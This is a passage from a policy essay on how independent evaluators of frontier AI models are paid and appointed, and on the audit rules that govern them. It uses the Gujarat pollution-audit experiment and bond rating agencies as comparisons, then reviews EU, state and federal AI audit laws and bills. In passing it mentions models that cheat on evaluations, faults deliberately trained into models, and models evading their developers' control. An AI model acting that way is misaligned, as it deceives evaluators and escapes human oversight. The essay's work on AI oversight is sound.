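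Under the usual system, factories that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees. Proper measurements at a typical textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors therefore often could not have afforded to take all the measurements they reported. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose.
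2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the factories.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the usual system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what somebody else measured soon afterward:

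| Measure | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just within the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than re-checkers found a pollutant within its limit, across all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent but did not disappear. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

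About six months after the last audits, emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories under the new system. A few extreme readings contributed to this reduction, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not fall significantly.

The number of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The regulator had threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where emissions exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where they were less than 1.5 times the limit. Factories apparently changed their behavior in response to honest reports mainly where they expected serious penalties.

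### Did the source of the money matter?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes, because the researchers made them together. Even the second change altered both the source of the auditor's pay and the amount, which nearly doubled. Duflo and colleagues thought that the changes depended on each other. A central fund would do little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings.

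Two non-randomized comparisons suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, regardless of who paid the basic fee. Auditors' pollution readings under the new system had been falling, but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the usual system after one of their clients in that group had been re-checked.

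Gujarat already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. Audit firms could not examine the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. These rules had not produced honest audits, which suggests that rotation and the threat of sanctions do little when the client chooses the auditor and hardly anyone checks the work.

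I expect fees to affect AI evaluators less than they affected Gujarat's auditors, who competed to sell reports for less than it cost to measure the pollution. Nothing comparable has come to light among the main AI evaluators, who are more likely to soften a sentence or leave out a comparison.

The re-checks would also be difficult to copy. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant, but two evaluators may disagree about whether a model's cheating reveals a lasting goal, and there is no agreed way to tell who is right. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a re-check, they would have a reason to use the re-checker's methods and could miss the same faults. A fairer bonus would reward them for finding faults deliberately trained into a model.

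### Credit rating agencies and accountants

Credit rating agencies have a conflict similar to Apollo's, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied the 1970s, when agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Moody's switched first, and its ratings were higher on average than those Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

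This isolates the source of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does, although it was not randomized and other things may have changed at the same time. The increase at Standard & Poor's was also limited to bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

Duflo and colleagues summarize two other studies that suggest business interests affect ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. A fee-charging evaluator might therefore benefit from separating the people who negotiate contracts from those who write the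 findings.

The evidence on accountants is more mixed. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to act on signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias toward management. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors of financially distressed companies were no less likely to warn that a client might go out of business when they earned more from it, whether for consulting or for the audit itself.

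The usual explanation is that a large accounting firm risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it approves bad accounts, and these losses could outweigh the fees from one client. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, but investors cannot easily sue them over a mistaken report. An evaluator with few clients also has more to lose by offending one. The accounting result therefore gives only modest reassurance that developers' fees don't change what evaluators report.

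### Who should hold the money?

Brundage and colleagues considered several ways to stop developers from paying their own auditors, but had too little evidence to recommend one. They wanted progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026.

#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would work as follows:

1. Each company contributes a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 percent.
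2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund and decides who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable.
3. The fund selects an assessor for each company and pays for the work.
4. Assessors who work with a single company move on after a set period.
5. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

In 2025, they estimated each company's contribution at $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would pay for 16 of the limited audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at up to $600,000 each. Basing contributions on capital spending is awkward, however, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might owe much less than one that builds data centers.

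The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work or dismissing a strict one, but it would not give the assessor access. Companies could also stop contributing unless something required them to continue, and the fund's first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group.

A fund could also put new pressure on assessors. If it were the only customer for this work, an assessor who offended its managers could not find such work elsewhere. The managers could cut the budget for everyone, or approve only the methods that developers found least troublesome, and no single company would be visibly responsible. The Shuttle's software board had this kind of power over Intermetrics and used it to cut short an analysis. The independence of the fund's managers therefore matters at least as much as pooling the money.

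#### A compulsory levy

A levy would require every frontier developer to contribute, so a company could no longer threaten to stop paying because it disliked a report. According to Brundage and colleagues, even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of auditors.

Developers would still have a reason to lobby whoever sets the levy's rate, and they could argue for spending the money on harmless topics. A law could make quiet cuts harder by fixing the rate as a share of revenue or computing costs and requiring the fund to disclose any work it turned down for lack of money. If an industry body administered the levy, developers could use its board to regain much of the control they lost when payment became compulsory.

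#### Direct public funding

A government can pay evaluators from taxes, as the UK does with AISI. Developers then have no direct say over the budget, and the evaluator doesn't have to please donors. But governments have interests of their own. A minister may want the country's AI companies to grow, or a defense ministry may already depend on a model the evaluator is testing.

The government can also cut the evaluators' budget, as the White House proposed to do to NASA's independent verification and validation program in 2026. Fixing the budget for several years would give evaluators some protection, because a minister angered by a report could not cut it immediately. Public funding would still not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

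#### Assignment by a third party

Someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator, regardless of who pays. This would address developers shopping for a lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the leading proposals for licensed private verifiers mainly because developers would typically select and pay the verifiers.

In Gujarat, the researchers had dozens of audit firms available and assigned each a share of the factories according to its capacity. AI has only a handful of specialized evaluators, and their expertise differs, so a purely random assignment might send an expert on biological weapons to investigate deception. A third party could instead choose among the teams qualified for a particular question.

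Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for auditors who need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. An evaluator studying how a developer trains its models would also need that time, though a longer assignment gives the two more time to become close. Assigning evaluators to developers would not remove the evaluators' hope of a future job, and a developer might share less with an evaluator it did not choose.

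#### Payment by insurers

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to want accurate evaluations. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers could be suitable for paying evaluators.

But insurers compete for customers and can win them by asking fewer questions. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be global and affect many systems at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. An insurer's losses are also limited by the policy or by its own bankruptcy, so it would have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would ruin it from one a thousand times worse.

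## Who would commission independent evaluation of AI models?

Someone has to order an evaluation and act on the result, regardless of who pays for it. For a NASA mission, NASA does both. It commissions the software, sets the requirements and loses the spacecraft if the software fails. It can also require its contractors to give the independent evaluators access to the software.

An AI company usually writes the behavior specification for its own model, tests the model and decides when to release it. It would lose money and reputation if the model caused a disaster, but much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Fortune (2026) complained that the companies building frontier models also decide what counts as passing a test. Millions of people and businesses pay to use these models, but they buy a finished product that none of them ordered, and most can do little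 more than switch to another provider.

### Why classical IV&V needs a separate customer

In classical IV&V, the IV&V team reports to the customer, who can require the developer by contract to give the team access and can refuse to accept the software. The customer also knows what the software is for and would suffer if it failed, so it has good reason to want to know about problems, even when they are found late and are expensive to fix.

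Without such a customer, checkers can report only to the developer or the public. A developer may want to hear about faults, but it gains from an early release and doesn't suffer all the harm a mistake causes. The public suffers more of that harm but can't demand access or delay the release.

Having NASA as a customer was not enough to protect the Shuttle's outside checkers, because NASA's own program office tried to end their work to save money. The most useful customer is therefore one whose success doesn't depend on delivering the product on time.

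The separate party doesn't have to buy the product either. Fortune pointed out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. Drug companies generally pay for those trials themselves. A regulator can therefore do much of the customer's job if it can demand evidence and withhold approval.

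### Who could take the customer's place?

A government agency is the most obvious candidate, because it can act for people who never chose to use a model and can enforce its demands by law. The US government has already acted somewhat like a customer refusing delivery. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Evidently, a government can stop a model without a law written for that purpose. But companies can prepare for such a decision, and outsiders can judge it, only if the government publishes the standard it applied.

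A large buyer could make independent evaluation a condition of purchase. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that buyers already want this kind of evidence, but Shea Brown, the head of the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't really tell which evaluators are competent. Buyers care mainly about their own use of a model. An insurance company that uses an AI agent to handle disputed claims needs to know whether the agent handles them properly, but it has little reason to pay to learn whether the same model would help somebody attack a power grid. A buyer also can't insist on tests of a model that the developer keeps for itself.

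Insurers would care about harm to outsiders if they had to pay for it. LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that insurers have commercial reasons to act as private regulators. Lower risks let them offer cheaper policies and attract more customers, and after they sell a policy, any later reduction in risk saves them money. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training and devices that monitor driving.

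So far, though, insurers know too little about AI to do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they cannot see which models their clients run, how clients govern them, or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. CSIS was discussing businesses that use AI, but an insurer covering a developer would face a similar problem. Reliable evaluations would make AI easier to insure, but insurers seem unlikely to create them on their own.

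An AI company's board could act fastest, since it can order any test and stop any release without a new law. However, the board is responsible for the company's success. Harm to outsiders matters to it both morally and financially, through possible lawsuits or lost sales, but only the financial risk is part of its ordinary business.

A licensed private verifier would do the checking, so someone else would still have to commission it. If the government grants the license, receives the reports and acts on them, it takes on most of the customer's role, and the verifier takes the place of Intermetrics. If the government only grants the license, and the developer receives the reports and acts on them, very little changes.

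### What the existing rules require

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, as well as evaluating it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

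The company appoints the evaluators and in practice would normally pay any who charge. It passes their reports to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, along with its own report on the model. A bad report doesn't automatically block a release, because the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act gives the Commission stronger powers than the code gives the evaluators. If a company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine companies that refuse. Such an evaluation would be close to classical IV&V, because someone other than the developer would commission it and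 could act on the result. But the Commission's power is mainly for enforcement, and it doesn't have to evaluate each new model.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described commitment, not an audit requirement.

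The developer decides whether to appoint an evaluator, whom to appoint and what to pay. Outsiders learn the results mainly through the developer's own summaries. A critical evaluation has no automatic consequence, though it could reveal that a company had broken its published framework. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

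#### Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

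The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organization. For individual staff, the law only requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest, which is looser than Apollo Research's policy of excluding anyone with a stake in the developer. The law also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client or how much of its income can come from that client.

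Auditors get access to all the material reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to re-examine the evidence.

The auditor's main task is to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, chiefly the duty to write and follow its own framework. NASA would call this verification. An auditor could find that a company followed a weak framework perfectly, and the law would not require the auditor to say that the framework was weak.

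The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. If the state's emergency management agency or attorney general asks for the report, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The audit provisions don't stop a company from releasing a model after a bad report, although the attorney general would learn where to look for violations.

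#### California's new rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. IVOs may charge a market rate, but their fee can't depend on the result. Their operations and management must be independent of the company they assess. Their annual reports to the state describe their methods, funding and governance, but not their findings about particular models.

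Some accounts make the law sound stronger than it is. LaCasse (2026) writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the designated organizations will assess new frontier models. But under the law's explicit terms, no developer has to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed, and described a version that would have protected verified developers from some lawsuits. The governor signed a version without that protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can now consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

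The companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarizes, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and forbids unregistered people to sell or carry out the audits it covers. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit and barred them from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced these periods with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. An auditor could therefore seek a job with a company as soon as the audit ends, unless the state interprets the general ban strictly.

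Neither law requires audits, but both prepare for future laws that might. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

#### The US voluntary framework

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. Because the government does the testing, the developer doesn't choose or pay an evaluator. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the export controls on Anthropic's models that month made participation look less voluntary.

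The government has kept the terms of its AI testing framework secret. LaCasse reports that the White House gave a few companies an outline in August and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check what protects the testers from political pressure, or what a model has to do to fail.

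| Rule | Who appoints and pays | Required independence | Who receives the findings | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Qualified, independent outsiders | Developer and European AI Office | Developer decides; Commission can intervene |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No financial interest; pay can't depend on the result | Developer first, then the state and public in redacted form | No automatic consequence |
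| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer, if it uses an evaluator | No specific test | Developer, which publishes summaries | No automatic consequence |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | No operational or management dependence; pay can't depend on the result | Developer | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| US voluntary framework | Government tests the model itself | Terms secret | Government | Terms secret |

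### The proposal for licensed verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers want to combine a government's authority with the expertise of private firms. The government would set safety outcomes and license the verifiers, which would compete to check whether developers achieve those outcomes. Supporters argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon become outdated. AI Frontiers traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who calls a version of it "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

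Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says independent verification would make the builder, the tester and the standard-setter three separate entities. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI companies. Connecticut has started a pilot program that can approve up to five verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study.

The most detailed federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large frontier developers to undergo an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

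This second check is closer to validation, because a developer could follow its framework and still fail. The bill would also apply the check to models that the company uses only internally. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of the idea's developers at Fathom discussed an earlier draft and compared independent verification to a crash test. The bill, however, requires the verifier to assess policies, monitoring and safeguards but doesn't clearly require it to run its own tests on the model. Applicants for a license must propose their benchmarks and methods, so the licensing rules would largely determine whether verifiers tested the model or mainly reviewed paperwork.

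The passing standard is also looser than it sounds, because safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple calculation, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass with a 1 percent chance of causing $9 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be $90 billion. The people who benefit may not be the ones who would suffer the damage, whereas NASA, as the customer for its own missions, stands to gain and lose from the same decision.

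"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes models that evade their developers' control, so an evaluator would have to consider some dangerous goals, but it would not cover a model that quietly manipulated its users for profit.

#### How independent would the verifiers be?

The bill comes closer than any of the state laws to the National Research Council's conditions for managerial independence. Verifiers would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. They would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, as the Council recommended. Every report would have to describe any limits on the verifier's access. Verifiers would have seven days to report new evidence that undermined an earlier favorable finding.

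The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond to any recommendations. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in its own report to the government. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to carry out the recommendations, but the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Companies that denied access or skipped the assessment could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

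Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Like NASA's checkers, the verifier would have no power to stop the work, but the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. The company could challenge either order.

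Financial independence is less certain. The bill leaves the verifiers' conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department, which would have to find that each applicant was independent of the AI industry. The developer would still choose among the licensed organizations and presumably pay the one it chose.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

AI Frontiers argues that letting developers choose their verifier is a key design flaw, because a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that any "pay-for-play business" will seem less than impartial, so accreditors should supervise such firms.

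In a voluntary system, developers hire verifiers to impress customers and courts, so they have some reason to avoid lenient verifiers, whose approval would be worth little. But customers would need to tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, and Brown's experience suggests that they can't yet. Developers have even less reason to avoid lenient verifiers in a compulsory system, because they need a report whether or not it impresses anyone.

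The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a license. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified were found to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the verifier a good reason to put its doubts in writing. But someone has to discover the inadequate safeguards first, and waiting for a disaster would be a poor way to do that. If a badly verified model had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be an 82 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years, and the verifier would appear competent during that time.

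Re-checks could expose leniency much sooner, and they seem to have made Gujarat's pollution auditors more accurate. The bill would let the government order extra assessments at any time, including to reproduce a verifier's findings. However, it sets no minimum number of re-checks, so a busy agency might order them only after something had gone wrong.

Because evaluators are scarce, there might be only a few licensed verifiers. A developer would then have less opportunity to shop around, but the government might hesitate to revoke a license if nobody else could take over the work. Under the bill, developers would not have to retain a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with capacity for the work. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which criticized NASA's progress on IV&V in 1991, to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers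 and whether they were independent.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim would have to show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since Fathom reports that open-ended liability discourages firms from entering the field. But fear of lawsuits is a common explanation for why accountants resist pressure from clients, and the bill would remove most of that fear for verifiers. Protection that covered honest mistakes but not gross negligence would preserve more of the incentive to resist.

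A simpler remedy would be to let the Commerce Department assign the verifier, much as NASA sends its projects to its Fairmont facility. But this would mostly eliminate competition, which supporters see as a main advantage of private verifiers, unless the department assigned work according to quality.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework that would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their test results, according to Quartz (2026). The company then circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, summarize its provisions on evaluators, which differ from those in the FRONTIER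 Act as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' status | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Payment | Developer retains the verifier; detailed rules to follow | Developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours after the verifier identifies it | 72 hours after the evaluator completes its assessment |
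| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce, subject to review | Federal judge |

The two deadlines could work very differently, despite looking alike. Under Anthropic's wording, an evaluator who discovered a danger in the second week of an 11-week assessment could apparently wait more than two months to report it. Registration is also a weaker safeguard than a license if the government doesn't have to judge an evaluator's competence and independence before work starts.

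Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. This is a serious objection, because the Commerce Department needed no judge when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. The FRONTIER Act would also narrow the government's options, because federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. But the Secretary could issue those orders directly.

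Requiring a judge's approval first would make the government present its evidence, which would protect companies from an official who wanted to punish them for political reasons. But it would also take time, and an evaluator's warning would be most valuable when there was little time to act. The FRONTIER Act's compromise, an immediate order that the company can then challenge, seems better suited to an emergency.

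Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June. After the criticism, the company said it would rewrite the wording that would override some state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). That revision alone would not change the provisions on evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws too. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier-safety laws, so it could replace Illinois's audits before they begin. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly. The sponsors have since described a narrower provision that would override state laws only on the subjects the bill regulates.

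The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, and strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), although it would still need President Trump's signature. Until such a law passes, no American evaluator can count on a customer that is both separate from the developer and bound by published rules.
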